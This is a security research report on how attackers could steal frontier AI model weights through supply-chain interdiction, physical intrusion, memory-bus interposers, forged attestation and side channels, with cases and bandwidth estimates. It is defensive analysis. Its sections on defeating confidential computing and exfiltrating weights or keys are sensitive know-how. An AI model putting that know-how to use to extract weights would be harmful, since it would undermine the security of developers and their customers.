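The pager attacks in Lebanon show that a state can also run a supplier of physical goods today. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded within minutes of each other. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Israeli operatives had hidden explosives inside the pagers' batteries and used front companies to sell them under the brand of a real Taiwanese firm. In November 2024, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he approved the operation. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had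 put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing.

The operation was meant to kill people, not to steal data, but it still needed a convincing product, a plausible seller and a customer who would place a bulk order. A front company would find it harder to sell accelerators to an AI developer, which buys them from a few well-known manufacturers, such as Nvidia, that a front company could not impersonate. But the developer also needs cables, power supplies, cooling equipment, network parts and repairs, and an unfamiliar supplier would stand out less in those markets.

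The Snowden files contain two thinner accounts of similar activity by European agencies, both from a wiki used by American intelligence staff. Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up a few front companies by 2005 to gain access to the supply chain for computer components, according to an official exchange with that service. The targets are unknown. France's service reportedly delivered computers and fax equipment to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. The French account is weaker because the wiki attributed it to "a cooperative source with indirect access". France declined to comment to The Intercept, and Germany did not respond.

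### The dispute over Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known allegation of hardware tampering. It reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to motherboards made in China for Supermicro, an American server company. The altered boards had allegedly reached more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. The chips allegedly connected to each board's baseboard management controller.

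Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources, including government officials and company insiders. Apple said there was "no truth" to the claim that it had found malicious chips. Amazon said the article contained too many inaccuracies to count, and Supermicro said that neither its customers nor an outside auditor had found any such chips. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt these denials. Two people Bloomberg had quoted by name were also sceptical.

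One of them was Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security and doubted Bloomberg's account of how the spies had used the management controller. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, thought an attack like the one described would have worked, but dismissed the story. These views are compatible, because an attack can be workable without anyone having used it on these boards.

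In a follow-up, Bloomberg reported that an American telecoms company had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server. FitzPatrick was again unconvinced. A longer Bloomberg article in February 2021 named several people, including former officials, who described warnings or concerns about tampering with Supermicro products. Supermicro rejected that account too. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting, but no one has made an altered board available for independent experts to examine. If the implants had reached dozens of companies, at least one should probably have surfaced by now.

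American intelligence agencies took the general danger seriously. In a secret 2009 estimate, they judged that China was conducting "probably supply chain operations", though they were more certain about other Chinese methods. A leaked wiki page from 2012 lists BIOS versions from two suppliers as "compromised", but that could mean only that they contained flaws. Neither document directly supports or refutes Bloomberg's claims. The public evidence of American supply-chain operations is much stronger than the evidence of Chinese ones, but this may have more to do with which country's files leaked than with which country conducts more of these operations.

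Factory tampering is also riskier for the attacker than interdiction. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called factory tampering plausible but highly risky for the attacker, who usually has safer options. Thousands of customers could discover an implant added to every board of a product line, while only one customer could discover an implant in an intercepted crate.

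### Trackers in AI servers

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China in breach of export controls. The report, carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the AI server supply chain also knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro.

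The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and even inside the servers. The supply-chain sources didn't know who had installed them or where on the route. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers. Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, but neither statement rules out that someone else installed the trackers.

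Nothing in the report suggests that these trackers accessed the servers' data or connected to their circuits. A tracker needs only a battery and a radio, while a device that steals weights has to read them and send them out. Still, the 2024 case shows that someone could open AI servers between factory and buyer and leave something inside, apparently without the manufacturer knowing. The resellers found some of the trackers, but they were probably looking for them, and some trackers were as large as a smartphone, so this is weak evidence that an ordinary buyer would notice a small implant.

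### China's questions to Nvidia

Two weeks before that report, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to locate its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips.

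The regulator published no chip or code showing such a function. Nvidia denied having any backdoors that would allow remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that hackers could also exploit a secret control built for governments. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993 with access for itself. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Nvidia accepted optional monitoring software under the customer's control but opposed permanent shutdown mechanisms in the hardware.

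The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that this was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. By 2026, Nvidia also had a product called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

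The ability to locate a chip is not a backdoor for reading its data, and none of this supports China's accusation about the H20. But a foreign customer cannot easily check Nvidia's denial, because the customer would have to trust Nvidia, which designed the chip, its firmware and the means of attesting to both.

### What smuggling reveals about custody

AI chips often change hands several times before they reach a user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. By one estimate, smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although nobody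 knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

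In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Supermicro servers to China, as announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The case is unrelated to the implants alleged by Bloomberg. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, according to Fox News. Vozpópuli's *Three people have been charged in a scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) adds that they repackaged shipments and used a hair dryer to move labels onto the replicas.

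One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is good evidence that there was a smuggling scheme, but Liaw's part in it remains an allegation.

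If the prosecutors are right, a serial number on a label is poor evidence of what is inside a box, even when the manufacturer sends people to inspect it. Someone who can repackage and relabel servers for profit has many of the skills an interdiction team needs. But unlike a smuggler, who diverts goods from the legitimate route, an interceptor has to return them to it on time and apparently untouched. None of these smuggling cases includes an allegation that anyone added an implant.

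Resale creates a more direct problem for whoever ends up with the equipment, because they may not know who held it earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation that found American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia. A developer that buys directly from the manufacturer deals with fewer unknown parties, but one that rents computing power has to rely on its provider's purchasing records.

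Feldgoise and colleagues favour checking a chip's location by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and trusted servers. This could reveal that a chip has gone to the wrong country, but not that someone opened the server containing it in a warehouse and then delivered it to the right address.

### How long such operations stay secret

The lack of a known case involving AI weights is only weak evidence that none has occurred. The NSA had intercepted Syria's equipment by June 2010, but the passage naming Syria was not public until January 2015, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* printed a fuller version of the newsletter. The discs became public after about six years, and the purchase of Crypto AG after fifty. Frontier model weights have been an obvious target for only a few years.

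The public learned about the NSA's interceptions from a leak, and detection played little part in exposing them. In their 2009 estimate, American intelligence agencies said they lacked the access and technology to detect such operations reliably.

There are also reasons to think interdiction is uncommon. The 2009 estimate called supply-chain operations "difficult and resource-intensive", and FitzPatrick pointed out that most organisations have plenty of weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without such operations. According to a leaked presentation from 2007, the NSA used them to reach "isolated or complex networks". A thief has little reason to use interdiction against an AI developer with poor network security, but a developer that isolates its weights well would look more like the targets for which the NSA developed the method.

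## How have intruders reached equipment inside buildings?

American government bodies have published details of more than 20,000 data breaches. RAND reports that almost 12 percent of them, or nearly 2,400, involved some physical element, but cautions that its source may define "physical element" differently than RAND does. American law mostly requires companies to report breaches of personal data, so the figure may include many stolen laptops and missing paper files. It also leaves out intrusions that victims never noticed.

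Individual cases give a better idea of how intruders get in. They need sorting by the intruder's purpose, because damaging a machine is easier than copying what is on it.

### Cleaners and mechanics

Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type, at the London office of the bank Sumitomo Mitsui. RAND says they were trying to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. An intruder can do little with a locked, encrypted computer at night, but a keylogger installed then can record the password when an employee logs in the next morning. For this reason, RAND considers encryption alone insufficient against someone with physical access.

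An AI developer with well-guarded server halls could still be open to this attack if engineers with access to the weights type their passwords in an ordinary office. RAND points out that the intruder's supposed job can be unrelated to the sensitive system, as long as it gets them into the room.

The best-known case involves Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that a mechanic had carried the malware in. According to RAND's summary, the mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's device. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies just to get this one person inside, and attacked five vendors beforehand. If that is right, plugging in the USB device was the last step of an operation that very few organisations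 could mount. Stuxnet became public in 2010, nine years before this account, which no government has confirmed.

Stuxnet was sabotage, so once the code was running, it could wreck centrifuges without sending anything back. Someone stealing weights from an equally isolated network would have to get terabytes of data out, perhaps by sending the mechanic on a second visit. The Natanz case is therefore good evidence that a state can reach isolated equipment, but much weaker evidence that it could steal a large model that way.

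An intruder without a cover story may be able to defeat the locks. RAND's evidence comes mostly from hotels. Researchers at the security company F-Secure found a flaw that let them copy master keys, and a burglar with a homemade device could exploit another flaw to open dozens of rooms. Activist hackers also got into security cameras made by the American company Verkada, which let them watch live feeds and reach some customers' internal networks. A burglar could have used the cameras to find blind spots, though the hackers didn't use them to help with a burglary.

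### Devices that employees carry in and out

Sometimes an employee unknowingly brings the attacker's device into the building. According to RAND, the malware Agent.btz, which infected the US Department of Defense in 2008, came from a USB device that someone found in a car park at a base in the Middle East. The infection led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

The Slovak security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that had used USB devices over 15 years to reach air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half of the families ran automatically when someone inserted the device, and almost half could receive commands and return results. Many operated for years before anyone detected them.

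Unlike Stuxnet, these cases show theft from isolated networks. But the stolen data usually left on USB drives, which suit documents and passwords better than a model that fills terabytes. The isolation may also be imperfect. One expert told RAND that classified networks with automatic testing for leaks to the internet had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

Employees also take work devices out of the building. American border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on his return from a trip to Chile and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. The officers worked for his own government and searched the phone openly. News outlets also reported a suspicion that someone had copied the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US Secretary of Commerce, during an official visit to China in late 2007. Neither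 case has a known result.

### Robbers and soldiers

Attackers broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years, according to RAND. The modest haul suggests that the robbers wanted hardware to sell. They would still have taken any data on the drives, and a buyer could have read any that was unencrypted.

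RAND uses this robbery as its example of an armed break-in, an attack it scored as likely infeasible for criminal groups. The robbers appear to have been ordinary criminals, which counts against that score. The score may still be defensible, because stealing some servers is easier than finding the ones that lead to a model's weights. Most criminals who want data would also rather hack remotely than assault a guard. But the Chicago case is a reason not to assume that only states would raid a data centre.

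On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the military sent armed troops to break into data centres nationwide, and the troops held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The military probably wanted to control communications, and RAND does not mention any copying of data. Locks and guards would do little to stop troops who came to steal a model. Encryption would help only if nobody on site could get to the keys, because a technician held at gunpoint would probably hand over any password they knew.

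The best-publicised American case of violence against an AI company so far had a motive other than theft. In April 2026 the authorities accused a 20-year-old Texan of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the authorities' account in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the fire damaged an outside gate and the man had intended to kill Altman. NTD's *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that he is also charged with trying to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, and that he was carrying an "anti-AI" document he had written.

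Those charges concern violence and arson, and an arson attempt is not evidence that anyone is trying to steal weights. An arsonist can do great damage from outside a building, while a thief has to get in, find the right machine and leave with the data. Guards and cameras help against both.

### Working from nearby

Close access is an old method of espionage. In one case that RAND describes, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy, without needing to touch the embassy's machine.

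Wireless networks are an easier target for such teams. In 2018 officials in The Hague caught Russian spies trying to hack the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with equipment hidden in the boot of a car. TechSpot attributes the method to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The team had to park close to the building, which put them at risk of arrest.

Later, Russian hackers found a way to do the same work remotely. The security company Volexity discovered what it called the "nearest neighbor attack" at an unnamed organisation in Washington, D.C. The hackers wanted intelligence on Ukraine, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*.

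The hackers first guessed passwords on the organisation's public-facing services until some worked, but those services also required a second proof of identity, so the passwords alone did not let them in over the internet. UNU, the United Nations University, says they then broke into the network of a nearby building and looked for a device, such as a laptop, that could connect both to that network and to the target's Wi-Fi. The stolen passwords worked on the Wi-Fi. TechSpot reports that the hackers went through as many as three separate networks and tried several more times after they were first discovered. Volexity's investigation took a month and a half.

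Volexity told SecurityWeek that the attack "effectively amounts to a close access operation" without the risk of arrest, which is one of the main deterrents to working close to a target. An AI developer can do little about its neighbours' security, but it can require a second proof of identity on its own Wi-Fi. Volexity says organisations have neglected Wi-Fi security while they secured their internet-facing services.

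The hackers gained access to an office network. A well-run developer would not let anyone reach model weights from its office network with only a password, but that network may hold credentials, staff directories and descriptions of the systems that store the weights.

According to RAND, a capable attacker can also reduce the risk of arrest by anonymously hiring local criminals to enter a building. The criminals then bear nearly all of the danger.

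### A small computer in a bank

Criminals can also leave a device inside a building and use it remotely. In 2025 the security company Group-IB reported that a criminal group known as UNC2891 had physically connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, to the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. The group fitted it with a 4G modem so that they could reach the bank's internal network through the mobile phone system, without passing through the bank's internet defences.

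Hackers attacked a bank's ATMs with a hidden Raspberry Pi and custom malware, planning to make fraudulent withdrawals, but the heist failed. The device made contact every ten minutes, and the group named its malware after ordinary Linux programs, according to TechRadar's *Talk about an unexpected charge*. Investigators first noticed strange activity on one of the bank's monitoring servers, then traced it to the Raspberry Pi, according to TechSpot's *Hackers use hidden Raspberry Pi and custom malware to attack bank ATMs*.

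Group-IB later gave a fuller account of the group's work, describing three separate intrusions at two Indonesian banks, beginning in February 2022. The planted computer was one tool in a much larger operation, in which the criminals organised everything from the first compromised computer to the collection of cash, according to Red Hot Cyber's *ATMs targeted! Cybersecurity experts reveal an attack campaign targeting ATMs* (2025).

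Group-IB's claim that the tactic was unprecedented seems too strong, because Schneier on Security's *Banks Attacked through Malicious Hardware Connected to the Local Network* (2018) covered similar attacks seven years earlier. A reader of the blog recalled a 2013 attack on Barclays, a British bank, in which criminals used a KVM switch, a box that lets one keyboard and screen control several computers.

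A device like this would be useful to a weight thief because traffic sent over its modem never crosses the developer's own internet connection, where the company may be watching for large transfers. Mobile upload speeds would slow the theft but not prevent it. At a steady 20 megabits per second, a plausible speed for 4G, one terabyte takes a little over four and a half days. Getting the weights to the device is harder. The device would need credentials for a machine that holds them, and moving terabytes across the internal network could raise an alarm.

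### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices on about 30 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television and hidden it in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

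Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of planting a hidden recorder in a meeting room. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports further allegations. Before the recorder appeared, the engineer used a productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October he allegedly returned to the room and seemed to look behind the television. That day, security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found his wallet and identity card, along with a second, similar recorder.

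The authorities arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of theft of source code or customer data.

Whether he was working for anyone else is disputed. Prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge granted him $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the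 investigation was over, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

A microphone can pick up the kind of algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, though not model weights. The meetings in that room often dealt with confidential research and technical progress. A recording might also help someone plan to steal weights, for instance by revealing who has access to them. OpenAI found the recorder quickly, but it was behind a television in a room that people used. Staff would find it much harder to spot a device of the same size inside one of thousands of closed servers.

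## What can an attacker gain by touching a running AI server?

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to send it out of the building depends on the speed of the connection.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion bits | About 22 hours | About 254 years |
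| Two-trillion-parameter model | 16 trillion bits | About 44 hours | About 507 years |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A few millionths of a second | A quarter of a second |

The larger model is a realistic size, since NVIDIA uses a two-trillion-parameter model in performance figures for its Vera Rubin racks.

An ordinary office connection can reach the higher speed. A hidden device that uses a weak radio, or disguises its messages as routine traffic, may be limited to a speed nearer the lower one. To send one terabyte within a year, it would have to transmit about 254 kilobits per second, continuously and undetected. Small implants are therefore much better suited to stealing keys, passwords and other credentials than to stealing the weights themselves. A key lets the thief decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way, and a password may give access to a machine with a faster connection.

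An attacker who walks out with a drive avoids the bandwidth problem, but has to get past the guards, leave before anyone notices the drive is missing, and decrypt it. An implant that sends out only the key could let the attacker decrypt the drive, so the two methods work well together.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable states, proposes a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold weights. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. This would make bulk copying over the network impractical, but an attacker could still send out an encryption key in moments, and the drives would need guarding.

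### Recording the weights on their way to the accelerator

Without confidential computing, the weights cross the PCIe link between a server's main processors and its accelerators in plaintext. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, a 2021 attack in which an observer reconstructed neural networks exactly from recorded PCIe traffic, without needing to interact with the GPU or the software running the model. Those networks were tiny compared with today's frontier models.

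The weights cross the link only when a model starts up, so an attacker who attaches a recording device after that must wait for a restart or cause one. The device must then either store terabytes of data until someone collects it or send the data over a fast connection.

Interpreting the recording is less of an obstacle, because common software for running models, such as PyTorch and vLLM, puts weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. According to Jain and colleagues, this regularity lets a thief work out the model's layers and parameter values from raw data. Their defence, CloakLM, slows traffic on the link, shuffles the weights and scatters them across the accelerator's memory. It ran Llama and Qwen models at close to normal speed. But it aims to make theft harder, and an attacker who can read the map of where the software put the weights can undo the scrambling.

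### How confidential computing keeps weights encrypted

Confidential computing creates an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. Intel's version for the main processor is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a physical server with others. The operator's software never holds the key that encrypts the virtual machine's memory.

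NVIDIA's GPUs need one of these processors to provide this protection. When the protected virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive keys for their messages. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the encryption mixes in a value that changes with every message, so identical messages look different on the link. A tag attached to each message exposes tampering, and a counter stops an attacker from resending an old message. The GPU also blocks the baseboard management controller from reaching customer data and disables a debugging port.

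In NVIDIA's reference design for running proprietary models on other organisations' equipment, the weights arrive encrypted, and the model's owner releases the decryption keys only after successful attestation.

The main processor's memory has weaker protection than the link to the GPU. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repetitions, which can reveal a secret. Nertney and Mandakolathur call the same behaviour "unacceptable" on the link to the GPU.

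Intel's older SGX technology for personal computers avoided this weakness by varying the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Server versions protect up to a terabyte. Intel and AMD gave up some security to make the technology practical for large workloads such as AI.

### What the vendors promise

The protection covers several kinds of physical interference. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes a threat model in which the attacker may record and alter traffic between processor and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, or detach the GPU. The threat model excludes attacks such as opening the chip's package to reach the memory inside, which are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Accelerator memory also loses its contents without power, so a thief who damages the package may lose the weights too.

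The vendors' statements about simpler physical attacks are harder to reconcile. In 2025 NVIDIA aimed to stop interposers from recording traffic to main memory as well as over PCIe, but Nertney and Mandakolathur left the protection of main memory to Intel and AMD. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption offers only "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and that it said so in 2021. AMD also excludes such attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* now excludes side channels, physical attacks in general, and a compromised administrator who controls the release of keys.

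Asad and Grunseid describe TDX as encrypted memory whose hardware detects attempts to replay old data, but Intel says that its standard memory encryption has no such protection against someone with physical access. A model owner who reads only a general description like theirs could easily miss this limitation.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer between a memory module and its slot. All three defeat protections that cloud companies sell to customers who don't want to trust the operator of the machine.

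| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection tested | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Physical access | Inside the server | To the motherboard | To a memory slot |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Attestation key | Access to protected memory | Attestation keys and other private keys |

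Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Its interposer reads data without altering it, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Within 45 minutes, the researchers extracted the key that a server uses to sign its attestation reports, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, actively interferes with memory by making two addresses lead to the same physical location. This gives the attacker access to areas that should be closed. The interposer can stay inactive at first, and according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it evaded the server's startup check for duplicate addresses. A buyer who tests a new server on arrival could therefore miss it.

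KU Leuven, the researchers' own university, says an attacker could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. It gives data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of who might get the necessary access. However, a technician who opened the right server could still find the attack's circuit board while it was in place.

The *TEE.fail* attack, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, matters for AI mainly because it works on recent servers. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as trustworthy. They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it does not hide the electrical signals between processor and memory.

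Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system kernel, its most privileged software. A dishonest employee of a cloud company might have kernel control, but a cleaner with an interposer would not. A state could combine a technician with a remote hacking team. Installing an interposer normally also means shutting down the server, though a short outage may attract little attention in a large data centre where equipment fails every day.

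Bus attacks on protected processors date back to at least 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues learned about a program's secrets by observing which memory addresses it used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000, and they say hobbyists could build it.

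That price is within the budget of OC1, RAND's weakest class of attacker, although RAND had rated extracting secrets from tamper-resistant hardware as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3. The comparison is imperfect because specialists developed these methods, a real thief would still have to reach the server, and the vendors never promised that this memory would resist tampering. But equipment costs are no longer a good reason to assume that only states could attempt such an attack.

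### What a forged report could unlock

Once the researchers had an Intel attestation key, they could sign a report claiming that any computer was protected. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as if it came from theirs. The GPU's report was genuine, but their workload ran without any protection. They tried this on two applications built with a tool called dstack, one of them a language model interface.

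They made the evidence about the machine around the GPU unreliable, but did not break the GPU's own key or read weights from its memory. Thiergart and colleagues note that even on Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checking depend on the main processor's protection. A successful attack on an Intel processor can therefore undermine trust in an NVIDIA accelerator that nobody has touched.

If a model owner's system releases the model's key to any machine with a valid attestation report, a thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key, forge a report and request the model's key. The thief would not have to touch the developer's own servers, but would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, and other access controls may block the request. The researchers did not attempt this against an AI developer. The attack follows from their result and from the way NVIDIA's reference design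 releases keys.

They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all held the same master key in SGX-protected memory. By extracting a private key from one machine, the researchers could obtain the master key and read data across the whole network. An AI developer that gave all its servers the same key to a model would run a similar risk, since the key from one compromised server would decrypt the copies on all the others.

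The risk is greatest when a developer installs a model on a customer's premises. NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for this arrangement and says it protects the model from the infrastructure's owner. A dishonest customer would have months alone with the server, full control of its operating system and no guards to get past. According to NVIDIA's threat model, the technology should stop such a customer from reading the weights through normal administrative controls, but not through a physical attack.

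### No repair for existing processors

Intel and AMD did not treat the attacks as faults they had to fix. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said that an integrity feature on some newer processors can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the later attack did not change its position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently a response to Battering RAM, takes the same position.

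AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access. AMD called it out of scope too, but released updates in December 2025 as an extra precaution. The responses may differ because AMD could address that attack with an update, whereas Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption built into its existing processors, according to Chuang and colleagues.

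*TEE Anchor*, published in 2026, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic. One reason is that Intel has already discontinued the version of SGX that resisted these attacks, in part because of its performance. The paper proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, so that a valid report from an unknown server is not enough to make it trusted. Some blockchain projects have started to check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only listed processors. A list would stop a thief from using a server bought elsewhere, but it would not stop someone with physical access to a listed one.

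*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracts, without an interposer, the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Guarding the building would therefore not be enough to keep attestation trustworthy on Milan processors. Milan is an older generation, so the result does not automatically apply to current AI servers.

None of the three memory-bus studies tested Vera, the main processor in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks. Without published tests or details of Vera's memory encryption, a buyer cannot tell whether it shares the Intel and AMD weakness.

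### Signals from the chip itself

Side-channel attacks can also target the weights themselves, by measuring a chip's electromagnetic signals or power use. *CSI NN* (Batina et al., 2019) recovered the weights of small networks from the electromagnetic signals of two microcontrollers, the simple chips that run household devices. The recovered copy of a network for reading handwritten digits was almost exactly as accurate as the original.

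*BarraCUDA* (Horvath et al.) brought the method closer to AI hardware by recovering parameters of image-recognition networks from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras. *TPUXtract* (Kurian et al., 2024) recovered the settings of a network's layers from Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, with 99.91% accuracy. The tests included ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, but the attack recovered the network's design and not its weights.

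A one-trillion-parameter model is about 40,000 times the size of ResNet-50. Even at a thousand parameters per second, a sensor would take about 32 years to recover the whole model. A data centre accelerator also performs many calculations at once, which makes it harder to separate the signal of any one weight, and a large model is spread over many accelerators. However, as Jain and colleagues point out, the weights of a model in service stay the same through millions of requests, so an attacker can combine repeated measurements.

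*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists electromagnetic attacks among the published work on NVIDIA GPUs, but says attacks on GPU hardware typically assume the attacker already shares the GPU with the victim. These experiments are good evidence that a company should not rely on a small device in a customer's hands to keep its weights secret, but weak evidence that anyone could recover a frontier model from outside a server.

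## Why is tampered firmware hard to find and remove?

A server's firmware starts before its operating system, and most security software starts only after both. An attacker who alters the firmware can therefore control the server before that software is running.

### How a server starts

Manufacturers arrange the stages differently, but this is a typical order:

| Stage | What it does | What an attacker who controls it can do |
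|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Checks the first firmware before it runs | Approve altered firmware in the later stages |
| BMC | Starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the main processors | Restart the server, change its start-up settings, install new firmware |
| Boot firmware | Sets up the processors, memory and devices, then looks for an operating system | Run code before the operating system and alter what loads next |
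| Device firmware | Runs the accelerators, network cards and drives | Read or alter data passing through the device |
| Bootloader | Loads the core of the operating system | Alter the operating system as it loads |
| Operating system | Runs drivers, security software and the model | Read most of what other software can read, until someone reinstalls the system |

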